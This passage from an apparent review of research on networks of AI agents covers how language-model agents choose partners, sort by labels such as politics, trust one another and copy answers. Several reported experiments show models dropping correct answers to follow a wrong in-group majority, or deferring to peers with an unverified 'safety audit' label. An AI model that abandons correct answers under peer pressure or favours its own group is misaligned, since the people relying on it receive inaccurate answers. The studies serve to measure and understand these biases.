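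Griffin and colleagues also let agents change their ties after many rounds of copying. An agent can drop a tie on its own if this raises its payoff, but a new tie forms only if both agents gain. With the payoffs above, if pure cooperators and pure defectors both remain after the copying, the cooperators drop the defectors and each kind forms ties with its own, which leaves two isolated groups. More generally, the researchers prove that if the network in a prisoner's dilemma settles, it consists of isolated groups in which all agents are tied to one another and use the same strategy.

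If every encounter benefits both agents, even a cooperator that meets a defector, all agents link to all others and form a single group. Agents in this model therefore split into separate groups only if some partners do them more harm than good. That could easily happen among AI agents if consulting another agent took time or paid computation.

Groups can also keep different habits without dropping any ties. In *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020) studied agents that copy better-rewarded actions within and across fixed communities. They proved that behaviour settles for a large class of games if the communities are connected and influence runs both ways. But they found that dividing a population into communities can create resting points that a fully mixed population would not have.

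Griffin and colleagues ran three examples of a game on the friendship network of a 34-member karate club. Two players each earn 2 if they choose the same strategy and lose 1 if they do not. Two of the examples ended in agreement. In the third, strategies stopped changing while members still differed.

Copying successful agents can correct mistakes only if mistakes make agents less successful. An agent whose program crashes can see a reason to copy one whose program runs. But if agents are rewarded for giving the same answer as their neighbours, a group that shares a wrong answer is rewarded as much as one that shares the right answer, so its members have no reason to copy the other group.

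### Learning opinions and trust together

Agents often cannot see who is doing well, so they have to judge others by what they say. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, October 2026) studies agents that learn what to believe and whom to trust from the same messages.

Each agent answers yes-or-no questions and tracks how much it trusts every other agent. At each step, a random sender tells a random receiver its answer to a random question. The receiver shifts its opinion towards that answer if it trusts the sender and away from it if it distrusts the sender. It also comes to trust the sender more if it already agreed with the answer, and less if it did not.

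| | Receiver already agrees | Receiver disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Sender is trusted | Opinion strengthens, trust rises | Opinion moves towards the sender's, trust falls |
| Sender is distrusted | Opinion weakens, trust rises | Opinion strengthens, distrust deepens |

Two of these combinations reinforce themselves. An agent that trusts and agrees with a sender will come to trust it more and agree with it more firmly, and an agent that distrusts and disagrees with a sender will become surer that the sender is wrong and unreliable. The other two combinations are unstable. If a trusted agent says something the receiver rejects, either the receiver's opinion or its trust has to change, and the one it is less certain of changes more. Small accidental agreements at the start can therefore grow into alliances, and small disagreements into hostility.

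Caticha and colleagues derived this rule as the best way for a single learner to learn from one source whose reliability is unknown. If a source is wrong more often than right on yes-or-no questions, the opposite of what it says is more likely to be true. The rule causes problems when everyone uses it to learn from everyone else, because no agent has an independent check on who is right.

To study discrimination, Caticha and colleagues gave every agent one of two labels, A or B, that carried no information about the questions. Some agents were biased and treated messages from agents with one label as more agreeable than they were, and messages from agents with the other label as less agreeable. The researchers varied the strength of the bias and the share of biased agents in simulated populations of 100, and found four collective states.

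- With little or no bias, the agents formed two camps. Members of a camp agreed with and trusted one another and distrusted the other camp. Chance differences at the start determined who joined which camp, and the labels played no part.
- When bias in favour of the agents' own label was common, the camps followed the labels. Agents trusted their own label, distrusted the other and held opposing opinions.
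- When that bias was strong but many agents ignored the labels, trust followed the labels while opinions did not. The agents that ignored the labels kept up a division of opinion that cut across them.
- When bias in favour of the other label was common, agents tended to distrust those with their own label, and no consistent camps formed. Three agents that share a label cannot all give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, so mutual distrust among them has no stable pattern of opinion to match.

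The two camps that formed without bias matter most for AI agents, because the agents had no preference for their own kind and no restriction on contact. Caticha and colleagues confirmed this result in eight runs with 400 agents. Each agent heard from every other about 500 times, so the network was not segregated at all. Yet errors would be harder to correct between these camps than under bounded confidence, where agents ignore distant opinions, because here a correct answer from the other camp makes the receiver more confident in its mistake.

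The outcome depends on the details of the rule. When the researchers made agents perceive all messages as somewhat more agreeable than they were, regardless of sender, trust spread and the population reached consensus. The opposite shift produced general distrust. The researchers note that a simpler learning rule, which strengthens associations without this optimisation, does not lead to discrimination.

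Caticha and colleagues tested the two updates separately on one language model, gpt-5.6-luna. To test the opinion update, they gave the model six records from a fictional archive as evidence on a question, such as which of two invented canal locks opened first. They also told it how many of 20 earlier questions another analyst had answered correctly. They then measured how much contrary evidence it took to reverse the model's answer, with and without a statement from the analyst. Of 550 measured opinion changes, 94.7 percent went in the direction the rule predicts.

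In the test of trust, the model received an opinion on an uncontroversial subject, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education, and a history of another agent's remarks. It estimated the chance that the other agent's judgement was sound, once before and once after a new remark that agreed or disagreed with its own opinion. Of the 712 changes in this estimate, 86.0 percent were in the predicted direction.

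The opinion test is less worrying than the trust test. Its prompt stated the analyst's record, so it was sensible to discount a poor analyst or even believe the opposite of what the analyst said. In the trust test, the model had no such record and judged the other agent's soundness largely by whether the two agreed, which can turn ordinary disagreement into distrust.

Neither test showed distrust arising from disagreement and then changing the model's opinions. Trust came from a stated track record in one test and from past agreement in the other. All four collective states come from simulations of much simpler learners, each of which uses adjustable weights to turn a list of 30 numbers, representing a question, into a yes or no. Caticha and colleagues did not simulate populations of language models, but they name doing so as the first step for further work.

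## Experiments on whom AI agents choose as partners

In all of the models above, the designer decides how agents pick their partners. Several researchers have instead let a language model choose. Agents mostly picked partners like themselves in some of these experiments and partners unlike themselves in others.

### Choosing friends from a list

Papachristou and Yuan (2025), in *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, gave each of 50 agents a hobby, a favourite colour and a location in the United States, each drawn at random from three options. Every agent saw the others' attributes and chose up to five partners. The agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. With every model, agents chose partners with a shared attribute more often than they would have by chance.

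Favourite colour mattered about as much as hobby. The researchers compare this to psychology experiments in which arbitrary distinctions were enough to make people favour their own group. A lucky number between 0 and 9 had a much weaker but still measurable effect.

Papachristou and Yuan then turned to real networks: Facebook friendships at three American colleges, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts among a company's employees. They removed one of a person's ties and had a model choose a contact in that person's place. The candidates were the former contact and several people with no tie to the chooser. The researchers then estimated how much three qualities of a candidate mattered:

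chance of choosing a candidate ∝ (popularity)^a × (similarity)^b × (shared contacts)^c

Popularity is the candidate's number of ties. The model favoured candidates with more of a quality if the exponent b is positive, and avoided them if it is negative. With b = 1.95, a candidate with twice the similarity score of an otherwise equal rival is about 3.9 times as likely to be chosen. The table shows some of the estimates from the study's preprint, Papachristou and Yuan (2024), *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*.

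| Network | Model | Popularity | Similarity | Shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech friendships | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.59 |
| Caltech friendships | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Caltech friendships | Llama 3 70B | 0.28 | 2.43 | 0.84 |
| Company | GPT-4 | 0.42 | −1.84 | 0.94 |
| Company | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |
| Company | Llama 3 70B | 1.04 | −0.36 | 0.71 |

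In the Andorran phone network, four of the five models gave similarity more weight than they did at Caltech, and shared contacts counted slightly against a candidate. In the company, every model gave similarity a negative weight.

Subordinates in the company said they chose managers to advance their careers, so the negative weights do not mean that agents wanted partners unlike themselves. Because every employee was either a manager or a subordinate, a subordinate who preferred high-status partners counted as choosing someone different, while a manager with the same preference would count as choosing someone similar.

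Papachristou and Yuan also surveyed 100 people who imagined themselves as college students and 103 who imagined themselves as employees without management duties. In both settings, people and models ranked similarity, popularity and shared contacts in the same order of importance. Three qualities have only six possible orders, so this is a weak test, but people's and models' estimated chances of choosing each candidate were also close.

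The models' choices were much more uniform than people's. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Human nature also manifests in AI*, Papachristou says this could be concerning because human preferences are generally more diverse. The uniformity could also affect how isolated groups become, because when tastes vary, some members form ties that most others would not, and those ties may connect groups.

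### Adding politics, religion or gender to the list

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) collected over a million choices from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. Each network began with four agents, all connected to one another. Newcomers then joined one at a time, and each picked a few partners from a random selection of members.

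When the list gave only each member's number of ties, all four models tended to pick the most popular members. The researchers then added an attribute with two values, such as liberal or conservative, and told each newcomer which value it had. In these runs, each newcomer saw up to 50 members and picked three, and newcomers kept joining until the network had 350 agents.

For each of the seven attributes in the main analysis, agents now tended to connect with others who shared it, even though the list still showed who was popular. Politics had the strongest effect, with an assortativity coefficient r above 0.95. If the two political camps were equally large, this means more than 97.5 percent of ties were within a camp. Gender and education had the weakest effects. GPT-4o Mini's networks were the most strongly sorted, with r close to 1 for almost every attribute. Gemini's were the least sorted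 on average and varied more between attributes.

Gender also had an uneven effect. About 45 percent of ties were from female newcomers to female members, but only about 25 percent were from male newcomers to male members. If half of the newcomers were male, male agents chose women about as often as men, while female agents rarely chose men. Newcomers without a college degree likewise chose graduates more often than graduates chose them. As with the company's managers, some candidates attracted newcomers from both groups.

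The models had few grounds for choosing besides one attribute and a popularity count. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which six models chose friends for 50 fictional Americans, each with a gender, age, race, religion and political affiliation. Politics still had the largest effect in all six models, and it divided the fictional friends more than it divides people in real social networks. Adding interests to the descriptions did not reduce the political divide. A language model had made up the interests, and they followed political stereotypes.

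### Choosing a partner for a task

*Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents choose collaborators rather than friends. A "host" agent received a task, such as planning a software company's entry into the Japanese market, and chose one of six partners. The prompt described all six as having the same model, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differing only in personality. Five each scored high on one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the sixth was average on all five.

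In 150 of the 375 trials, the host had no personality of its own. These neutral hosts chose the conscientious candidate 68.7 percent of the time, the open one 22.0 percent and the neurotic one 9.3 percent, and never chose the other three. Their choices depended heavily on the task. They chose the open candidate for every creative task and the conscientious one for nearly all of the planning and problem-solving tasks. They chose the neurotic candidate, which was described as quick to notice risks, for over a third of the analytical tasks.

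In the other 225 trials, the host had one of the five marked personalities. A conscientious host might pick a conscientious partner because it is drawn to a similar personality, or because it considers conscientiousness useful for the task, as neutral hosts did. Conscientious hosts would pick conscientious partners more often than the neutral hosts' 68.7 percent if similarity attracted them, and at the same rate if only fit to the task mattered.

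The actual rate was 28.9 percent. Conscientious hosts chose the neurotic candidate 35.6 percent of the time and the open one 33.3 percent. They typically explained that the partner they chose would supply what they lacked.

Across all five kinds of host, only 11.1 percent of choices went to the host's own type, compared with the 16.7 percent expected from random picks. Wang and colleagues suggest that fit to the task could produce such a low rate by itself, because most hosts were not the type the task called for, but their own baseline results contradict this. The five kinds of host were equally common, and neutral hosts never chose the average candidate, so hosts that ignored their own personality would have matched it in one trial out of five, or 45 times in total, rather than the 25 times observed.

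Conscientious hosts account for about 18 of the 20 missing matches. Extraverted and agreeable hosts never chose their own type, but neither did neutral hosts, so this isn't evidence that they avoided it. The evidence that hosts seek partners with a different personality therefore comes mostly from conscientious hosts.

The result also comes from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose partners from short descriptions and never worked with them. Each description combined a strength with a drawback, and the exact wording may have affected the choices. The agreeable candidate, for instance, was "reluctant to voice disagreement", which would put off anyone looking for a critical colleague.

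### Which agents become central

Agents can also judge potential partners by what those partners write. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied this with networks of 100 agents that either combined partial evidence to answer a question or debated the answer. At each step, the software proposed several connections. For each one, one agent sent a message to persuade the other to connect, and the recipient decided how much text, how many extra rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to allow for the connection.

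Each network contained two types of agent, and the researchers measured a type's influence as the ratio of its outgoing to its incoming communication. When the types ran on different models from one family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the stronger model usually became more influential. But an agent's role could matter more than its model. Agents told to explain became more central than agents told to verify, as did proponents in a debate compared with opponents. This generally held even when the explainers and proponents ran on a weaker Gemini model than the verifiers and opponents.

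Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, because capable agents stay at the edge of the network. The effect is a particular problem for error-checking if those agents are the verifiers, since they may notice a mistake but have little influence over the agents that made it.

To see how claims spread, the researchers kept the finished networks unchanged and ran five rounds of communication on each of 50 questions. False claims from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. True evidence also spread better from the centre. Over the five rounds, the share of agents giving correct answers rose when the more reliable type was central and fell when the less reliable type was.

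The researchers also reduced how much the dominant type of agent could communicate to the other type. In question-answering, this modestly improved accuracy when the dominant agents were less reliable, but gradually lowered it when they were more reliable.

Part of the hierarchy came from the software, which more often proposed types of agent that already had more communication. A hierarchy also differs from segregation. If every agent listened mainly to the GPT-4.1 agents, those agents would dominate the network, but there would be no separate groups.

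### Keeping and dropping partners

Unlike the agents above, those in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025) could decide to end a tie. Eight agents started with a dollar each and played 16 rounds of a cooperation game. In each round, an agent could either cooperate, paying 5 cents per partner to give each partner 10 cents, or defect and pay nothing. The software then picked a partner or a non-partner at random. Based on the other's last action, the agent decided whether to keep or drop the tie with a partner, or whether to add one with a non-partner.

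In the mixed groups, two agents ran on each of four small language models. Mistral agents cooperated 94 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the shape of the initial network, and Phi-3 agents 28 to 37 percent. In the model by Griffin and colleagues, differences like this could lead cooperators to cut off defectors and form an isolated group.

The mixed networks gained ties. Those that started from a random network went from an average of 2.5 ties per agent to 5, out of a possible 7. An agent in one of two isolated groups of four can have at most three ties, so the typical run cannot have ended in such a split. Networks of only Gemma 3 agents, which cooperated less than Mistral or Llama 3 agents, lost ties.

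Agents also responded to their instructions, cooperating on average 65 percent of the time when these were neutral, 89 percent when told to maximise their own wealth and 93 percent when told to maximise society's. Because agents chose their ties based on what others had done, changing the prompt could also change the network. Fardnia and colleagues did not measure whether agents running on the same model tended to connect with each other.

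In a more recent experiment, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, November 2026), 50 agents could post publicly, send private messages, join group chats or do nothing. They had no game to play and no list to choose from. Each had a persona and a memory that it wrote for itself. The researchers ran the same world ten times with Qwen3.5, and also tried other models and personas.

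The agents sorted only weakly by personality and did not sort by region. They contacted many others at first but soon stopped talking to most of them. From one hour to the next, a pair in contact had about a 57 percent chance of falling silent, while a pair that had fallen silent had only a 1.4 percent chance of resuming. The few pairs that stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row usually kept talking.

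Alisch and colleagues used the model's internal activity to estimate the emotions and traits that each agent expressed. Pairs whose expression was similar and unusually strong in their first two hours of contact became lasting partners at 1.24 times the average rate for emotions and 1.30 times for traits. This is a kind of attraction to similarity in conversational manner rather than background. The effect did not appear in ten further worlds that ran on Llama 4 Scout.

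### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | What the agent chose by | Purpose of the tie | Did agents choose similar partners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papachristou and Yuan, colleges | List of personal attributes | Friendship | More often than chance |
| Papachristou and Yuan, company | List with job rank | Professional contact | Less often, as subordinates chose managers |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | One attribute and popularity | Joining a social network | More often, especially for politics |
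| Wang and colleagues | Personality descriptions | Working on a task | Less often than chance |
| Alisch and colleagues | Conversation | None given | Not by region, weakly by personality |

Alisch and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier ones to the lists. They argue that an agent given a list of labelled candidates will naturally choose by the labels. This would explain why agents sorted strongly when the prompt contained little besides a political label, and weakly when they met through conversation. But the hosts in *Not Birds of a Feather* also chose from a list, on which only personality differed, and did not favour their own type, so an agent that can choose by label won't necessarily prefer a match.

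Whether agents choose similar partners may depend on the attribute. Shared politics is a common reason for friendship, but a careful planner has less reason to hire another careful planner. The attribute doesn't have to be useful, though, since agents also chose partners who shared their favourite colour.

The direction most likely changed because the ties had different purposes. Papachristou and Yuan found that the same models favoured similar people in a college setting and managers in a company setting. But the attributes the models saw also differed. The college lists included details such as majors and graduation years, while the company list gave job rank. A cleaner test, which none of these experiments ran, would show agents the same candidates twice, asking once for a friend and once for a partner on a programming task.

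Some prompts also invite role-play. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's prompt began, "You are a new member joining a growing social network", and one of Chang and colleagues' prompts asked the model to be a 54-year-old Asian woman and name her future friends. A model may respond with what it has learned about such people, and people tend to befriend those like themselves. The result would then reflect the model's representation of human friendships, just as the simulated Chicago households reflected DeepSeek's representation of residents. But role-play can't be the whole explanation, because the hosts in *Not Birds of a Feather* also played assigned characters.

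The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations, in which labels give agents a basis for sorting and the purpose of the connection affects whether they look for a partner with a matching label. None of these experiments told agents which of several models each candidate ran on and then measured whether they preferred their own model, so it is unclear whether a Claude agent would rather consult another Claude agent. Even if it would, it might still adopt other agents' answers. Experiments on identity labels and conformity test whose answers agents adopt.

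### From preference to separation

Agents can prefer similar partners without splitting into isolated groups. In the experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, the network could not have split, however strong the preference, because it began as one connected group, every newcomer formed ties to existing members, and no agent ever dropped a tie. The final network of 350 agents had about 1,044 ties. With two equally large political camps and an r of 0.95, about 26 of these ties would still have linked the camps, so a correction could have passed between them, though by few routes.

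Papachristou and Yuan also found that the models' choices barely changed the overall structure of the real networks, including the sizes of their connected parts. But the models added at most 5 percent more ties, so the experiment did not test what would happen if agents chose every tie.

Conversely, agents can lose contact without preferring similar agents. In the free-form worlds of Alisch and colleagues, most pairs stopped talking even though the agents hardly sorted by background. If an agent talks to only one or two others, few agents can catch its mistakes, whether or not its partners resemble it. The researchers expect agents that share a task to form broader networks, since the agents in their experiment had no reason to stay in contact.

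In Holme and Newman's model, isolated groups form because agents copy their neighbours' opinions and also replace neighbours who disagree. Testing this with language models would require agents that can do both during the same run. Agents on live platforms can change whom they follow while they influence one another, but researchers do not control who meets whom. Among the controlled experiments, Zhang and Krishnamurthy studied both how ties form and how claims spread, but they fixed the ties before they measured the spread.

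## Experiments on whom AI agents copy

Choosing a partner determines which answers an agent sees, but the agent still has to decide which to adopt. Researchers usually study that decision by fixing the answers and varying only who appears to have given them. In most of these experiments, agents follow members of their own group more readily than outsiders, even when the groups are meaningless.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

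In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported an experiment in which people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same, plainly wrong answer. The participants repeated the wrong answer about 32 percent of the time. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave language models a similar test. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it received the question again in a fresh context, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong letter and no reasons. The researchers then calculated:

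conformity rate = questions on which the model switched to the peers' wrong answer / questions it had answered correctly alone

Researchers tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles. Without group labels, the models conformed 13.3 percent of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled its seven peers as members of that group or another.

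| Label | Wrong majority from the in-group | Wrong majority from the out-group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistant or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The arbitrary colour labels produced the largest drop in conformity to outsiders. The exception was human majorities, which models conformed to about as often as unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may have learned in training to defer to people, or may treat unlabelled participants as human.

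The evidence on model families is mixed. Models were significantly less likely to follow a majority from another family, but they were not significantly more likely to follow one from their own (p = 0.086 across all 12 models). Ten of the 12 did conform more to their own family. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, lowered the average because it conformed 40.8 percent of the time without labels and less often with any label. Without that model, the same-family increase is 4.4 percentage points and statistically significant, although a result that depends on excluding a model after seeing the data is weaker evidence than a planned test. The other family was always GPT, so some of the resistance to outsiders could reflect what the models had learned about GPT in particular.

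Labels affect people in the same directions but much more strongly. Soffer and colleagues report that Abrams and colleagues found in 1990 that people's conformity rose from 32 to 58 percent when the wrong majority belonged to their own group, and fell to 8 percent when it belonged to another. The effect on AI agents also extends beyond simple labels. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), agents with assigned personas adopted wrong answers more often from sources with a similar identity.

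### When an outsider gives the correct answer

Asch found that one ally who gave the correct answer cut people's conformity from about 32 to 5.5 percent. Soffer and colleagues tried the same with models by having one of the seven peers answer correctly. They also repeated the experiment with an instruction to reason before answering.

| Wrong majority | Correct dissenter | Answer only | With reasoning |
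|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| No labels | One, no label | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| In-group | None | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| In-group | In-group | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| In-group | Out-group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Out-group | None | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Out-group | In-group | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Out-group | Out-group | 8.3% | 5.3% |

An unlabelled dissenter did not significantly change how much the models conformed on average. The four largest models conformed slightly less when one was present, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Most small and medium-sized models gave up the wrong answer only when nearly half or more of their peers opposed it.

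When the model's own group was wrong, a correct dissenter from the out-group raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 percent. The model may move away from the correct answer because an outsider gave it, which would also explain why an in-group dissenter made models less likely to follow a wrong out-group majority. Similarly, in simulations by Caticha and colleagues, agents that had learned to distrust a sender shifted their opinions away from whatever it told them.

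Reasoning removed most of these effects. It halved conformity when there were no labels, and the average effects of in-group and out-group majorities were no longer significant. An out-group dissenter also no longer significantly increased conformity to a wrong in-group majority. Small effects of the colour labels remained, and an in-group dissenter still reduced conformity to a wrong out-group majority. But Soffer and colleagues, citing Qu and colleagues, note that reasoning also makes models less likely to accept a majority that is right.

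Labels that suggest reliability had larger effects than group labels. When a prompt described the wrong majority as having passed a safety audit or as trained to follow safety guidelines, conformity reached 23.5 percent. Adding a correct dissenter without this credential raised conformity to 35.8 percent. The credential was an unverified sentence in the prompt, and safety training would not make an agent better at science questions.

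The experiment used only questions that the model had already answered correctly on its own. The results therefore show how peers can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer, but not whether an outsider can lead it to correct a wrong one. Resisting outsiders was an advantage here because the out-group majority was always wrong. If a model discounts correct majorities from other groups in the same way, it will miss their corrections.

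### Family labels and writing style

The researchers scripted the peers' answers, so no Llama model wrote the ones labelled Llama. Real agents write their own messages, and they might recognise their own model family by its style, especially since models that grade answers often favour their own outputs. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) separated the label from the style.

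Groups of 9 to 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families played two games. In one, the agents voted until at least 75 percent of them backed the same leader. In the other, they voted to remove one another until the number left was no larger than the smallest family's starting size. In each round, every agent sent its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice, then saw only the messages addressed to it. All agents won or lost together, so none gained by supporting its own family.

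The researchers showed the agents either no family labels, true labels, or false labels made by shuffling the true ones. They then looked for communities of agents whose votes tended to match the votes they had received. They compared these communities with the families using a score that is close to 0 if the groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| Labels the agents saw | Grouping compared with the communities | Choosing a leader | Removing agents |
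|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The agents grouped by the labels in their prompts rather than by the models they ran on. The highest scores in the bottom row come from teams of nine, where the false labels unavoidably overlapped with the true families. The agents also split when the labels were colour names instead of family names, so the effect does not depend on the families' reputations.

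Del Giudice and colleagues also measured the probability that each agent's model assigned to its peers' messages. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their own family, with or without labels. When the labels were false, this difference still followed the true families. The probability that a model assigned to casting the same vote as a peer followed the labels instead. The agents' writing therefore carried some information about their true families, but that information had little influence on whose votes they copied.

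Across the two games, labelled groups needed on average 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to reach a decision. Labels also lowered the success rate from 96 to 81 percent. In a further test, agents discussed difficult science questions while electing a leader, whose answer counted as the group's. The labels lowered the rate of correct answers by about a tenth. Some groups may have run out of time before electing anyone, so this drop does not show that errors went uncorrected.

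These agents split along the labels even though they could reason before voting. Reasoning removed most of the label effects in the results of Soffer and colleagues, but the decisions there were different. A model can try to work out the answer to a science question, but it has few grounds besides labels for choosing among interchangeable candidates in an election. Even in the test with science questions, these agents voted for a leader and not directly for an answer.

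### Where the favouritism comes from

Models could have picked up group favouritism from their training text. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found more positive sentences about "us" and more negative ones about "them" in four large collections of training text. Most of the language models it tested showed about as much bias as the human writers. Models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to out-groups, but not significantly less favourable to in-groups.

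Favouritism can also build up while agents interact. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) gave each of 20 agents one of two invented labels, Kappa or Tilon, and ran each simulation for 500 turns. The software paired agents at random, and the active agent chose an action such as complimenting, cooperating with, criticising or gossiping to its partner. Each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount, and the agents saw their own scores in later prompts.

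All six models favoured their own group when the labels were visible, and none did when the labels were hidden. By the end of the simulations, average trust in the in-group was between 0.014 and 0.100 higher than trust in the out-group, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing. The agents directed their positive actions more towards their own group but did not act more negatively overall, so a count of hostile actions would have missed the bias.

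The gap narrowed in all six models when agents could make only two high-value offers in every ten turns. Lee had expected this scarcity to maintain or increase the bias, as competition for resources can in people. The narrower gap does not necessarily mean that the labels influenced agents less, because the limit applied to two of the three actions that raised trust, including cooperation, which raised it most.

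Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues that team labels alone matter little once agents have to give up their own points to be generous. Groups of usually eight agents were divided into two teams with arbitrary names and played ten rounds. In each round, every agent split ten points between a teammate and a member of the other team. The agents then made separate test decisions, with or without a record of those rounds. Agents could keep points for themselves in only one of the two versions, where giving points away left them with fewer.

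Without the record, GPT-4.1 mini gave its teammate 6.2 points more than the outsider when it could keep nothing, but only 1.8 more when it could keep points. Adding the record increased this favouritism by 3.8 points when the model could keep points and by 0.4 when it could not. The label effect fell in all 12 OpenAI models that had a large one. Favouritism based on the record also extended to strangers with a familiar label.

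Chen tested what the agents were learning from the record by replacing it with invented histories. The agents copied the way their group treated outsiders. Favouritism nearly vanished when everyone in the history had split points evenly. In all 15 OpenAI models, agents favoured the outsiders if their own team had done so in the history.

The starting point mattered a lot for GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models. Its agents split nearly everything evenly when they played with one another, so they had no favouritism to copy. When Chen gave them a history in which each team had favoured itself, they gave their own team 5.6 points more. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to the other team but hardly copied favouritism to its own.

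An individual's past behaviour could matter more than its team. Chen tested this with a history in which each team favoured itself, but one teammate had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the teammate. If the same holds for answers, a group might accept corrections from an outsider with a visible record of being right. But Chen measured gifts of points, not whether agents believed one another, and the size of the effects varied with prompt wording, particularly for weaker models.

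### Imitating what pays

Favouritism spread among Chen's agents because they saw others practise it, whereas agents in evolutionary game theory copy a strategy because it earns more. Language models may benefit less from copying than people do. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), agents made repeated guesses about where in a space the payoff was highest. Agents running on a language model with default settings copied another agent's position 77 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people. People who copied more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.69), but the link was much weaker for the language models (0.25). The models' guesses quickly became alike, so they explored less of the space. These correlations do not directly show whom the agents copied, so the models may have followed successful agents and still gained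 little.

In several other experiments, a formula and not the language model decides who copies whom. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents share restaurant bills in groups of four. An agent could cooperate by ordering a cheap meal or order an expensive one, most of which the others would pay for. Llama 3 70B chose the meals and decided whom to punish. After each meal, the software compared an agent A with a randomly chosen agent B:

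chance that A adopts B's strategy = 1 / (1 + e^−(B's payoff − A's payoff))

A switched half of the time if both had earned the same, and 88 percent of the time if B had earned 2 more. When the researchers let the model set the cost of punishment, agents that ordered expensive meals until someone punished them took over. When a punishment cost its target three or six times as much as the punisher, strategies of punishing selfishness spread instead. The researchers ran only one simulation for each of six set-ups, so the details could easily be due to chance. Because the formula controlled the copying, the results do not show whether Llama would have chosen to imitate the better-paid agent.

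In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), less successful simulated users of AI agents copied more successful users' choice of model, or the general attitude they wanted the model to take. They could not copy the detailed strategy, because users usually cannot see it. If most users ended up with the same model, their agents' errors could become more correlated even if no agent copied another's answer. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple rule-based agents copied strategies that had earned higher payoffs, but the language-model agents did not copy strategies directly. They adapted to the outcomes they observed and voted on a norm for the group.

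When choosing whom to copy, agents can also look at which group is doing well instead of which individual. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in *When groups attract*, using a mathematical model where individuals belong to several overlapping groups. In each group, cooperators each pay 1 into a pot, which grows by some factor before all the group's members share it equally.

Suppose the pot doubles and one agent belongs to two groups of four. In a group with three cooperators, each cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector earns 1.5, an average of 0.75. In a group with one cooperator, the cooperator loses 0.5 and each defector earns 0.5, an average of 0.25. An agent that compares individuals tends to copy the defector with 1.5. An agent that compares groups tends to pick the group with three cooperators, and if it then copies a random member, it will probably copy a cooperator.

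Copying from successful groups supported cooperation most across thousands of simulated networks and 24 real ones. But an agent can compare groups only if it belongs to more than one. When the whole population formed a single group, the three copying rules together never favoured cooperation. The same problem would arise in an isolated cluster, because its members cannot see when another group is doing better.

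In a short final test, the researchers asked models from six families, including Claude, Gemini and GPT, which of three copying rules they preferred. The models favoured picking a successful group and then copying a successful member of it. Between the two simpler rules, they slightly preferred copying successful individuals to copying successful groups. The test measured only stated preferences, because the models did not go on to copy anyone.

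### Copying while partners change

Very few experiments with language models let agents both copy one another and replace their partners during the same run, as agents do in Holme and Newman's model. Soffer and colleagues scripted the peers, and Lee drew partners at random. *When groups attract* used fixed networks, and the software in the restaurant experiment picked the agents to compare.

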